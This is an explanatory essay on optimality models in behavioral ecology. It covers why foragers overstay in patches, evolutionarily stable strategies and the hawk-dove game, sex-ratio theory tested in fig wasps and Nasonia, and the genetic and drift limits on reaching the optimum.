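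In Nonacs's model, the theorem predicts behavior best for parents that feed their young, and one pattern in his survey fits this. Of the 25 surveyed studies that had a known result and were not about mating, 21 involved animals that were probably foraging for their own survival or, for parasitic wasps, searching for hosts. The animals mostly overstayed in 18 of those 21. The other four studies involved animals likely to have dependent young, and of these only Kacelnik's starlings mostly overstayed. Four studies are too few to establish a difference, and Nonacs noted that researchers had rarely tested animals with young.

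Independent evidence shows that predators affect how animals use patches, but they don't always make animals stay longer. In a model by the ecologist Joel Brown, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of harvest no longer makes up for the energy it spends, the danger it faces and the other activities it gives up, so it should leave a dangerous patch earlier. Experiments supported this prediction, as kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when the risk was higher. Predation can explain overstaying only if staying makes an animal safer, as it does in Nonacs's model.

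How predators affect the time an animal spends in a patch depends on how they hunt. Nonacs suggested that desert rodents should stay longer in each patch if they are avoiding rattlesnakes, which lie in wait, but should spend more time in refuges if they are avoiding owls. Few of the studies he surveyed recorded the data needed to check such predictions. Many were also done in laboratories without predators, where predation could explain the animals' behavior only if they had brought their caution in from the wild.

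The evidence for the influence of energy reserves is more direct. In the model, animals with large reserves generally deplete patches further. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Alan Kamil and colleagues, blue jays stayed too long in empty patches, and they stayed even longer when they had been fed beforehand. Feeding changed the birds' state directly and had the effect the model predicts, although a fed bird may also just be less eager to move.

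*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) describes a similar change within single sessions. The optimal stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. Rats began with visits near or below those lengths, then stayed increasingly long, in some conditions reaching nearly double the optimum. A fixed tendency to overstay can't explain this change, but fatigue could, and so could growing reserves, since the rats gained food during the session.

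### Imprecise timing

Real animals vary in when they leave a patch, even under the same conditions, whereas an animal that followed the theorem exactly would always leave at the same moment. Foragers also overstay, and Cash-Padgett and Hayden (2020), in *Behavioural variability contributes to over-staying in patchy foraging*, proposed that this variability might itself be a reason to stay longer. They examined the choices of three rhesus macaques in a computerized foraging task and concluded that variability explains part of the overstaying.

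In the example with the 40-second trip, leaving too early lowers an animal's long-term rate more than leaving too late. An animal that leaves after 10 seconds instead of the optimal 20 loses 10 percent of its rate, while one that leaves after 30 seconds loses less than 4 percent. If an animal can't time its departures well, so that half its visits are 10 seconds shorter than it aims for and half are 10 seconds longer, it does better to overstay by 5 seconds on average. It gains 0.636 joules per second if it aims for 25 seconds, compared with 0.625 if it aims for 20.

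So random errors can lead to a consistent bias if the animal's behavior compensates for them. Imprecise timing is then a constraint that the original model left out. The size of the bias depends on the gain curve and on how imprecise the animal is. In this example, even errors as large as 10 seconds on a 20-second stay justify overstaying by only about a quarter.

Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, tested whether random choice could account for the variability in leaving times. In their model, the animal's probability of leaving at each moment rises as the reward from the patch falls. They compared the model with data from 68 people on two tasks and from eight rats, and found that the model was enough to explain how much each individual's leaving times varied. They mention overstaying as one possible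 way of compensating for this randomness.

This explanation is easier to test than the one based on predators, because researchers can measure an animal's variability from the same visits without guessing at unseen dangers. They could also check whether the individuals with the least precise timing overstay the most, but they would need more than three macaques.

### Uncertainty and delay

In the theorem, the animal behaves as if it knows how good its patch is. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, modeled a forager that has to infer the patch's quality from how often it finds food. Even when it uses the evidence as well as possible, it tends to stay too long in poor patches and leave rich ones too early. It takes time to learn that a patch is poor, and a run of bad luck can make a rich patch look poor.

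Some animals in Nonacs's survey made both of these mistakes. Great tits in a 1984 experiment left rich patches too soon and poor ones too late, and rats in another study overused bad patches and underused good ones. Parasitic wasps stayed too long in the less profitable patches but improved with experience, as they would if they were learning. But pigeons in one study overstayed most in the better patches, the opposite of what the model predicts. Uncertainty about patch type also can't easily explain why animals overstay when all the patches are alike.

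Another possibility is that animals undervalue delayed rewards. An animal that stays gets a small reward soon, while one that leaves has to travel before it gets a larger one. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) compares how rats forage with how they choose between rewards at different delays. In one of its foraging experiments, the reward from a patch shrank by either 8 or 16 microliters with each trial. Rats left sooner when it shrank faster, as the theorem predicts, but stayed about two trials too long on average. Rats showed a similar bias in the choice task. Because that task doesn't involve leaving a patch, this is some of the best evidence that a more general feature of how rats make decisions contributes to overstaying.

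Most of these causes could operate together. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) also found that rats overstayed. It suggests that the most general explanation is that rats are optimizing more than food, since wild animals also have to deal with predators, companions and rivals, and can learn about their surroundings as they feed. This explanation is plausible, but like the harm to the parent in Lack's model, it explains very little until someone measures the other benefits separately. The paper calls for experiments that vary food and the other factors together.

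A full explanation would also have to cover the animals that don't overstay. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024), some people overstayed on a task where gerbils did not. The experimenters had told the people that trying to find every reward would hurt their performance, and nothing in their training results or their answers afterward suggested that they had misunderstood.

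*Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023) studied a large, genetically varied group of rats. The rats stayed longer when the delay between patches was longer, as they should, but they stayed too long when delays were short and left too early when delays were long. Animals that adjust too little to travel time would show this pattern. In the example with 60-joule patches, an animal that always stayed for 20 seconds would leave 10 seconds too late with 10-second trips and 10 seconds too early with 90-second trips. A researcher who tested it only with short trips would conclude that it was biased toward staying.

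## When the best behavior depends on what others do

Many payoffs depend on what the rest of the population does, unlike the energy a great tit gets from a mealworm. Attacking a rival over food may work well among animals that run away and badly among animals that fight back. Biologists call this *frequency dependence*, because the success of a behavior depends on how many others use it.

The best choice can change as more animals adopt it. Biologists call this frequency dependence and analyze it with evolutionary game theory. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, note that without frequency dependence, a game model of a continuous trait, such as body length or waiting time, effectively reduces to ordinary optimization. The basic prey-choice and patch models are simple cases without frequency dependence, so the modeler can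 treat each animal alone.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Animals of the same species often fight without seriously hurting each other. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack a rival who turns and exposes his side. The accepted explanation used to be that deadly fights would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected to this explanation much as Lack had objected to the old account of clutch size, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

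To answer, they introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can beat. Write *E*(*I*, *J*) for the expected payoff, in reproductive success, to an animal that plays strategy *I* against an opponent that plays *J*. Then *I* is an ESS if, for every alternative *J*, one of these conditions holds:

- *E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), or
- *E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

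When almost everyone plays *I*, almost every opponent plays *I*, so a rare mutant playing *J* fails if it does worse against *I* than *I* does against itself. The other condition applies when *J* does equally well against *I*. *J* can then become more common through genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. Players of *J* will then start to meet each other, and *I* can resist them only if it does better against *J* than *J* does against itself.

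Maynard Smith and Price simulated fights in which two animals take turns, and each can fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Winning was worth 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of causing one. They ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies, including these four:

- A hawk always fights dangerously.
- A mouse never does, and runs away if its opponent does.
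- A retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then fights back.
- A prober-retaliator also fights back, but now and then it attacks first and presses on if the opponent doesn't retaliate.

Hawks lost 19.5 points on average when they met other hawks, while mice earned 19.5 against hawks by leaving unharmed. A population of hawks is therefore unstable. Retaliators earned 29 points against each other, and no other strategy did better against them. So restraint can spread because it benefits the individual, as long as animals retaliate when attacked. The result depends on the payoffs. If one dangerous move caused serious injury 90 percent of the time, striking first would be advantageous, and hawk would be an evolutionarily stable strategy.

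Maynard Smith and Price called retaliator an ESS, but it narrowly fails their own definition. Mice and retaliators never escalate fights with each other or with their own type, so both earn 29 points against either opponent, and the definition's second condition doesn't break the tie. Mice can therefore become more common by drift. Once mice exceed about 7 percent of the population, prober-retaliators, which exploit them, replace retaliators as the most common type.

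### Hawks and doves

The best-known game in biology is a one-move simplification of this simulation, as Grodwohl and Parker (2023) recount in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. Hawks fight for it, and doves display but retreat if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C* through injury. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the resource. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the resource, and neither is hurt.

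With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 2 |

A lone hawk among doves earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks lose 3, so doves spread. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p* on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.4, which is *V*/*C*. Hawks do better and become more common when *p* is below 0.4, and doves do when it is above 0.4.

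The population could consist of 40 percent hawks and 60 percent doves, or every animal could play hawk in 40 percent of its contests. The mixed strategy satisfies the second ESS condition. Hawks and doves both earn 1.2 against it, the same as it earns against itself. But it loses only 1.2 against a hawk, while a hawk loses 3 against another hawk, and it earns 2.8 against a dove, while a dove earns 2 against another dove.

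At the stable point, everyone earns 1.2 on average, compared with 2 in a population of only doves. The average payoff is 2 − 5*p*², which falls with every hawk added, yet selection favors hawks until they make up 40 percent. If injuries were less severe, the outcome would be worse still. With *C* = 3, against a hawk, another hawk earns 0.5 and a dove earns 0, so hawks take over completely and everyone ends up with 0.5.

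Selection can therefore lead to an outcome that is worse for every member of the population than another they could all have had. When 40 percent of the population are hawks, no individual gains by switching, because hawks and doves do equally well. A biologist who looked for the behavior that benefits the population most would wrongly predict that every animal plays dove.

Maynard Smith and Price also analyzed a more wasteful contest, in which neither animal can hurt the other and whichever persists longer wins a prize that adds *v* to its fitness. Both animals lose fitness as they wait. No fixed limit on waiting is stable, because a mutant that holds out slightly longer would beat everyone, and once reaching the limit takes away more fitness than the prize adds, a mutant that gives up at once does better. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, where *x*, the most fitness the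 animal will lose before giving up, has probability density (1/*v*)*e*^(−*x*/*v*). At this equilibrium, every limit has the same average payoff, and a limit of zero gains nothing, so on average the animals gain nothing from the contest. They could have gained *v*/2 each on average by settling it at random without waiting.

### Digger wasps

When two strategies coexist in a stable mixture, they should be equally successful on average, which biologists can check in the field. Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979), in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, tested this in *Sphex ichneumoneus*, a wasp that nests in burrows. A female usually digs and stocks a burrow alone, but sometimes two females occupy the same one. They fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there.

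Their first model assumed that some females start burrows and others join them, and that the females who start burrows do better when someone joins. The field data clearly contradicted it. In their other model, some females dig burrows, which they often have to abandon because the burrows become temporarily unsuitable. Other females save themselves the digging by entering existing burrows, but they can't tell an abandoned burrow from one still in use. Sharing, in this model, is an unfortunate by-product of a tactic that works because so many burrows are empty.

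Entering should succeed more often when it is rare and less often as it spreads, because enterers depend on others to dig and become more likely to run into an occupant. The model's quantitative predictions fit one of the two North American populations very well but failed in the other. The model predicts equal success only at equilibrium, which the second population may not have had time to reach. That population may also have differed in some way the model leaves out. The study was still an achievement, because Brockmann and colleagues knew of hardly any other example of a mixed ESS in nature. But one fit and one failure are weak support for a general method, and models of sex ratios have a much longer record.

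### Why parents invest equally in sons and daughters

In most species with two sexes, males and females are about equally common. The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930, although the German biologist Carl Düsing had worked out much of the logic in the 1880s.

Every offspring has one mother and one father, so males as a group have as many offspring as females as a group. Suppose a population has 100 females and 50 males, and each female has 4 young. The 400 young have only 50 fathers, so males average 8 offspring each. A parent that produces sons will have more grandchildren than one that produces daughters, so genes for having sons will spread. As they do, males become more common and the advantage shrinks. It disappears when the sexes are equally common, and if males outnumber females, parents that produce daughters will have more grandchildren.

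This holds when sons and daughters need the same amount of food to raise. If a son needs twice as much, a parent can raise either one son or two daughters. The two choices produce equally many grandchildren only if a son has twice as many offspring as a daughter, which happens when there are half as many males as females. Parents in the population then give the same total amount of food to each sex, so Fisher's principle predicts equal *investment* and not necessarily equal numbers.

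At this balance, a parent that has only daughters does as well as one that has an even mix. The balance is stable because an excess of daughters in the population immediately makes sons more valuable. It can also be as wasteful as the balance between hawks and doves. In a species whose males mate but don't help raise young, a population with 10 percent males could produce 80 percent more young than one with equal numbers of each sex, since 90 percent of its members would be mothers instead of 50 percent. But each male would have nine times as many offspring as each female, so selection would favor parents that had more sons.

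### Hamilton's formula

Fisher's argument assumes that sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967, the English biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that in many insects and mites, sons mostly compete with their brothers. One or a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the offspring mate with each other where they hatch, and the mated daughters leave to lay elsewhere. He called this *local mate competition*.

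Suppose *n* unrelated mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, and a fraction *x* of the eggs are sons. Mating is random within the group, which has (1 − *x*)/*x* females for every male. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with, because she passes on the same number of genes through each. Now suppose one mother replaces a daughter with a son.

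The new son mates with (1 − *x*)/*x* females on average. But the mother's other sons would have mated with a fraction 1/*n* of those, so she gains only

(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *x*)/*x*.

She loses the daughter. She also loses a possible mate for her sons, who would have had a 1/*n* chance of mating with her. The total loss is 1 + 1/*n*. At the stable sex ratio, gain and loss are equal:

(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *x*)/*x* = 1 + 1/*n*.

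Multiplying both sides by *nx* gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *x*) = (*n* + 1)*x*, and therefore

*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With two mothers, a quarter of the eggs should be sons. The fraction rises to 0.4 with five mothers and approaches Fisher's one half as the number grows. If the other mothers lay a larger share of sons than this, each son finds fewer mates, so an extra daughter gives a mother more grandchildren than an extra son would. The reverse is true if they lay a smaller share. Hamilton called the result the "unbeatable sex ratio," and Maynard Smith and Price named his work as one source of the ESS.

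For a single mother the formula gives zero, but daughters without mates would be useless to her, so the sensible reading is that she should lay just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters. With 100 eggs and 10 sons, she sends out 90 mated daughters, 80 percent more than if she had laid equal numbers of each sex. Because her sons don't compete with males from other mothers, selection reaches the efficient outcome that it misses under Fisher's conditions.

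Hamilton's formula needs a small correction for wasps. Their fertilized eggs become daughters and their unfertilized eggs become sons, so when relatives mate, mothers are more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. This favors daughters further. The predicted fraction of sons is Hamilton's formula multiplied by (1 + *F*)/(1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures how inbred the population is. With *F* = 0.2, the prediction for two mothers falls from 0.25 to 3/14, or about 0.21.

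### Werren's experiments with Nasonia

In 1980, the biologist John Werren published a test using *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The males, which can't fly, mate with the females that emerge around them. Sometimes a second wasp lays eggs in a pupa that another has already used, and the two usually lay different numbers of eggs. Hamilton's formula assumes equal clutches, so Werren worked out what proportion of sons the second wasp should produce.

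The reasoning is the same as before. Suppose the first wasp laid *a* sons, and the two clutches together contain *N* eggs. Balancing the gain from one more son against the loss of one daughter (and ignoring the correction for inbreeding) shows that the second wasp should lay enough sons to bring the total number of males to

√(*aN*/2).

If the first wasp laid 100 eggs, 10 of them sons, the predictions are:

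| Eggs the second wasp lays | Best percentage of sons |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 72 |
| 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 200 | 14 |

A wasp that adds only a few eggs to another wasp's should make them all sons, because they can mate with the first wasp's many daughters. If she lays more, additional sons compete increasingly with their brothers, so the percentage of sons should fall. This prediction is demanding because the percentage should follow a particular curve that would be hard to guess without the model.

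On average, Werren's wasps followed the prediction well. The second wasp to lay eggs laid mostly sons when her clutch was relatively small and mostly daughters when it was larger. These averages don't establish that each wasp behaved optimally, and Steven Orzack later found differences among *Nasonia* females that don't show up in an average.

### The record in fig wasps

Pollinating fig wasps seem well suited to testing Hamilton's model. One or a few females crawl into a fig through a tiny opening, pollinate the flowers inside, lay their eggs in some of them and usually die there. Their sons hatch, mate with the females in the same fig and chew a hole that lets the mated females leave. Biologists can open a fig, count the dead mothers and the offspring, and compare the offspring's sex ratio with the one the formula predicts.

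Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, examined thirteen species and found that sex ratios in broods with one or two mothers agreed qualitatively with the theory. He argued that the fit was closer for situations that a species meets often. We would expect this if selection is responsible, because in a species whose figs nearly always contain one mother, a gene that improves the sex ratio for three mothers will rarely make any difference. This also lets us predict where the theory should fail, which is more useful than explaining the failures afterwards.

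Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, gathered 36 data sets on 25 species. The direction of the response was very consistent. The proportion of sons fell in only 2 of 33 data sets when a second mother was present, and in only 1 of 25 with a third.

On average, the fraction of sons was 0.015 below the prediction in broods with two mothers and 0.043 below it in broods with three. These errors are small compared with those in many patch-leaving studies, where animals could stay twice as long as predicted. But they are systematic, since broods with three mothers had fewer sons than predicted in 17 of 20 species. The larger error with three mothers fits Herre's argument if figs with three mothers are less common than figs with two.

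Small errors may persist because they barely reduce fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated that when two mothers share a fig and each lays 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but anything from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9 percent of the maximum fitness. Selection can act on even smaller differences in populations this large, but the best number of sons depends on how many eggs the other mother lays and how many of those are sons.

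They considered several other reasons why the wasps seem to lay too many daughters:

- Some figs contain two species of pollinator that look alike. Researchers who miss this count too many mothers and predict too many sons.
- The model is about eggs, but researchers count adults, and often more than 10 percent of the young die first. In one species, about 23 percent of male larvae died, compared with less than 7 percent of females. In another species, though, more of the females died.
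- A second mother may arrive after the first has finished. The theory then predicts fewer sons overall than if they had laid at the same time. This can't explain experiments in which researchers put the mothers into the fig in quick succession.

At least one source of error has the opposite effect, making the wasps' shortage of sons look smaller. Mothers of many species leave the fig after laying, so researchers who count the bodies inside will underestimate the number of mothers and predict too few sons.

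Across 39 species of fig wasp, lone mothers averaged about 12 percent sons, more than the existing theory predicts for clutches of their size. The largest clutches have about one male for every 24 females, which suggests that wasps could manage with far fewer males than the average. Extra males may help the brood escape the fig. In *Kradibia tentacularis*, a single male digs an exit 63 percent of the time, and four males do so 89 percent of the time. A mother may also produce extra sons in case another female arrives later. As this explanation predicts, lone mothers produce more sons in species where females often share a fig.

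### Counting rivals or laying sons first

A wasp could match Hamilton's prediction without detecting other mothers. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, researchers killed mothers of five species an hour after they began to lay. Sons made up 66 to 70 percent of the offspring from that first hour, compared with 14 to 21 percent over a mother's whole life, so these wasps lay most of their sons first.

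As a made-up example, suppose every wasp lays 10 male eggs and then only female ones, and a fig has room for 100 eggs. A wasp on her own lays 10 male eggs and 90 female. If two wasps share the fig equally, each has room for only 50 eggs, so she lays 10 male and 40 female, and the proportion of males rises from a tenth to a fifth.

| Mothers in the fig | Sons under Hamilton's formula | Sons if every mother lays 10 sons first |
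|---|---|---|
| 1 | As few as possible | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The fixed rule roughly matches the formula for up to five mothers but is far off for larger numbers. Real broods also become male-biased when researchers put unnaturally many mothers in one fig. Kjellberg and colleagues (2005) therefore argued that biologists should reexamine the fig wasp data to see whether females count their rivals or only their own eggs.

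Both seem to happen. In 7 of 12 species that Greeff and Kjellberg compared, mothers laid about as many sons with one other mother present as they did alone, but fewer daughters, as the fixed rule predicts. But in 13 species, mothers laid more sons when other mothers were present, which a shortage of room can't explain.

Experiments on two species support the same conclusion. In one species, a mother still laid more sons when researchers had sterilized her companion by irradiating it or cutting off its egg-laying organ. In the other, Greeff and Newman (2010) found that females seemed to adjust to the size of the other mother's clutch as well as their own. A model that included both clutch sizes explained the data 36 times better than one that included only the female's own. Even so, large clutches contained too few sons, which typically reduced fitness by about 1 percent.

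The response can also go wrong. *Ceratosolen galili* females change their sex ratio when they share a fig with females of *Ceratosolen arabicus*, even though the other species' sons don't compete with theirs. In *Blastophaga nipponica*, a mother responds to a newcomer that enters within half an hour but not to one that enters four hours later. So the wasps seem to use simple cues that usually, but not always, indicate rivals.

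Most of the benefit comes from having a female-biased brood at all, and adjusting the bias to the number of mothers adds much less. Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that claims of a close match between wasps and theory have been exaggerated. They think selection could have shaped the timing of sons and daughters, and perhaps the sons-first pattern itself, but they say no one yet knows how much of the variation in sex ratios is adaptive and how much is a by-product.

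### Birds and mammals

Sex ratio theory has been much less successful in birds and mammals. Local mate competition is rare in them, so researchers usually test other predictions. In 1973, Robert Trivers and Dan Willard argued that a mother in good condition should have sons if strong males father many young and weak males father few. On the Scottish island of Rum, dominant female red deer had more sons than subordinate females did, as the argument predicts, but the pattern disappeared as the deer became more crowded.

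The most striking result in birds comes from the Seychelles warbler. Daughters often stay and help their parents raise more young, which is useful on a territory with plenty of insects but a burden on a poor one. Jan Komdeur and colleagues reported in 1997 that pairs on poor territories had 77 percent sons, while those on rich territories had 13 percent. When the researchers moved pairs from poor territories to rich ones, the pairs switched from mostly sons to mostly daughters. Few other birds have shown such a clear effect, and researchers who pooled many studies found at most a weak general tendency to adjust the sex ratio.

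Part of the difference is how much control mothers have over the sex of their offspring. A wasp determines the sex of an egg by fertilizing it or not. In birds and mammals, sex chromosomes determine it, which makes adjustment harder, although the warblers show that it is sometimes possible. Other genetic obstacles can also keep selection from reaching an optimum.

The predictions are also less certain. For a red deer, the value of a son depends on the mother's condition, how much of it she passes on, the competition he will face years later and the resources she uses to raise him. For a fig wasp, a biologist can largely predict the sex ratio by counting mothers. A mother gives her young no care after laying, and male and female eggs seem to take the same resources to produce, so their numbers are a good measure of her investment in each sex. The currency, mated daughters plus matings by sons,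 is very close to fitness itself, whereas energy per second is a much less direct measure of it.

The benefits of behaving optimally are larger too. A lone fig wasp can gain 80 percent in fitness by laying 10 percent sons instead of 50, while the predator in the earlier prey-choice example lost only 2.5 percent of its food by eating half of the prey it should have ignored. Selection therefore acts strongly on the wasp's sex ratio but weakly on the predator's exact diet.

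Biologists also chose fig wasps partly because the wasps' lives match the model so well. If they had picked insects at random, they would have found many species in which brothers don't compete for mates and Hamilton's formula predicts nothing unusual.

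## Why selection need not reach the optimum

A biologist can calculate the sex ratio that would give a fig wasp the most grandchildren, but fig wasps won't necessarily evolve it. Whether they do also depends on how they inherit their behavior, how many of them there are, which mutations occur and how long conditions stay the same. Optimality models and evolutionary games mostly leave these factors out.

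### The phenotypic gambit

Biologists seldom know which genes affect a behavior. Hamilton's formula needed a small correction for the way wasps inherit genes, but biologists could test it without finding a gene for laying sons. In 1984, Alan Grafen, who had studied the digger wasps, named this approach the *phenotypic gambit*. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behavior. The gambit is the bet that biologists can ignore a trait's genetics when they predict how selection will change it.

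The modeler pretends that each strategy has its own gene, that offspring inherit the strategy of a single parent, and that mutation produces every strategy in the set often enough for it to have a chance to spread. This makes the problem much smaller. *Adaptive Topographies and Equilibrium Selection in an Evolutionary Game* points out that the number of types in a fuller model can grow exponentially with the number of genes. Two variants of each of 20 genes give more than a million combinations.

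Hardly any animal inherits behavior so simply. For the bet to succeed, the real genetics must lead the population to the same strategy as the imaginary genetics would. Some combination of genes must produce the best strategy and pass it on reliably, and the population must be large enough and conditions steady enough for that combination to spread. Grafen (2008) writes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that many field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that organisms act as if they more or less maximize fitness, while theorists have disagreed about whether this is justified.

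### When the best type doesn't breed true

The best-known example of an obstacle to reaching the optimum is the sickle-cell gene. In regions with malaria, people who inherit one copy have some protection against the disease, but people who inherit two have sickle-cell anemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two.

When the sickle gene is rare, nearly everyone who carries it has only one copy, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more people inherit two copies. If a fraction *q* of the genes are sickle genes, a normal gene's average fitness is 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*, because it is paired with another normal gene with probability 1 − *q*. A sickle gene's average fitness is (1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*. The two averages are equal when *q* = 1/9, and selection then stops changing the population.

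| Copies of the sickle gene | Fitness | Share of newborns when selection stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1% |

The sickle gene settles at a frequency of 11 percent, and only about 20 percent of people have the fittest type, which is one copy of the gene. Someone who made the phenotypic gambit would have predicted that everyone would have one copy. But this type can't breed true, because if every adult had one copy, half of their children would have either none or two.

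When a trait depends on several genes, sexual reproduction can break up good combinations. In a hypothetical insect species, one gene determines color, green or brown, and another determines resting place, leaves or bark. Each insect carries one copy of each gene, taken at random from its mother or its father. Green insects on leaves and brown insects on bark have a fitness of 1, and mismatched insects have a fitness of 0.5. If half the population is green on leaves and half is brown on bark, average fitness is 1. With random mating, half of all matings are between the two types, and half of the young from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness falls to 0.875.

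In this example, one of the two good combinations should eventually take over, because the more common one is broken up less often. But in 1964, the statistician P. A. P. Moran found a two-gene model in which average fitness decreased over time. The philosopher Jonathan Birch reports in *Fitness maximization* that the population in this model settled far from any peak in fitness, even though selection was the only force changing it. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are separated less often, but then a harmful gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one.

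A single gene can also affect several traits. If every mutation that improves an animal's foraging also weakens its immune system, selection may never improve foraging. A biologist who measures only food intake will then conclude that the animal forages poorly. Development can limit which traits are possible too, and some traits are by-products of others.

### Luck and population size

Even a useful mutation usually disappears. In a population of constant size, each copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average, but many leave none. Under the usual assumptions about random variation in family size, a new mutation with no effect has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in its first generation. A 1 percent advantage lowers this only to 36 percent, and the mutation faces a similar risk each generation until it becomes fairly common. A new mutation's chance of establishing itself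 in a large population is about twice its advantage, so one with a 1 percent advantage dies out about 98 times in 100.

Genetic drift can also overwhelm selection entirely if an advantage is small enough. Consider a population of *N* breeding animals, each with two copies of every gene. A new mutation with no effect has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually replacing all the alternatives. If each copy instead changes fitness by a small fraction *s*, the standard theory multiplies this chance by

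4*Ns* / (1 − *e*^(−4*Ns*)).

The table gives this factor for a mutation that raises fitness by 0.01 percent and for one that lowers it by the same amount.

| Breeding animals | Helpful mutation | Harmful mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | Practically 0 |

In a population of a thousand animals, a mutation that helps very slightly has only a slightly better chance of spreading to the whole population than one that harms very slightly. In a population of a million, selection strongly favors the helpful mutation and nearly always eliminates the harmful one. Roughly, random drift outweighs selection when *s*, the size of the mutation's effect on fitness, is well below 1/(4*N*), where *N* is the population size.

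The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argues from this result that selection can improve a trait only so far. As a trait gets better, the improvements still available tend to get smaller, while most mutations that affect it make it worse. Eventually the remaining improvements are too small for selection to overcome drift, and the trait stops improving at what Lynch calls the *drift barrier*. Small populations should reach it sooner, and farther from the optimum, than large ones. Lynch uses this to explain why bacteria, which have enormous populations, copy their DNA more accurately than animals do. The explanation requires a good supply of mutations that are harmful enough for selection to remove in a large population but not in a small one.

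Lynch also accused other biologists of treating evolution as nothing but natural selection. Pigliucci (2008), in *The Proper Role of Population Genetics in Modern Evolutionary Theory*, replied that nobody who had taken an introductory course in the subject could reasonably believe that. It is more useful to ask how large an effect drift could have on a given trait. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, 1/(4*N*) is 0.0025 percent. A loss of food that a field biologist can measure will usually reduce fitness by much more than this. Drift might explain why an animal's behavior falls very slightly short of the optimum, but it is a poor explanation for sunfish that stay in a patch more than twice as long as they should.

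### Waiting for the right mutation

A useful mutation may take a long time to arrive and spread. Suppose a mutation would give an animal a 1 percent advantage and occurs in one of every 100 million copies of a gene. In a population of 10,000, which has 20,000 copies, it will appear about once every 5,000 generations. It dies out 98 times in 100, so the population will wait about 250,000 generations on average for one that succeeds, and then around 2,000 more for it to spread to everyone. If the animal breeds once a year, its environment will have changed many times by then.

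Behavior usually depends on many genes, so many different mutations could move it in the right direction, and the wait may be much shorter. Gini and Hager (2012), in *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology*, describe a model by Malcom in which traits controlled by a small network of genes adapted quickly but stopped short of the optimum, while those controlled by a large network adapted more slowly but got closer.

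More time may not help a population at a local optimum, like the imaginary birds with small crops. In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this as a landscape, where height represents average fitness and position represents the population's genes. A local optimum is a peak in this landscape, and a valley may separate it from a higher peak.

The insects illustrate this if brown insects on bark now have a fitness of 1.2 and everything else stays the same. In a population that is entirely green and rests on leaves, a brown mutant on leaves is conspicuous, and so is a green mutant on bark. If the ordinary insects average two young each, an insect with both mutations can expect 2.4. But when it mates with an ordinary insect, only a quarter of the young inherit both genes. It therefore leaves an average of 0.6 young like itself, and the better type dies out. If the two genes were so close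 together that sex never separated them, and nothing else changed, half of the young would inherit both. The insect would then leave an average of 1.2 young like itself, and the better type could spread.

A further mutation could also free the population. Suppose a mottled insect has a fitness of 1.05 on leaves and 1.2 on bark. Mottling can spread while the insects still rest on leaves, and once it is common, a gene for resting on bark can spread too. *Game changing mutation* models this process by treating the genes as players in a game who all receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Without mutation, the population settles at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own move. A new mutation adds a move, so the old equilibrium may no longer hold.

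### The defense from long-term evolution

Some theorists have used this kind of escape to defend the phenotypic gambit. Eshel and Feldman (2001), in *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection*, distinguish two timescales. In the short term, selection changes how common the existing combinations of genes are, and the details of inheritance can stop it almost anywhere. In the long term, new mutations keep arriving, so a stopping point is temporary if one of them would let animals do better.

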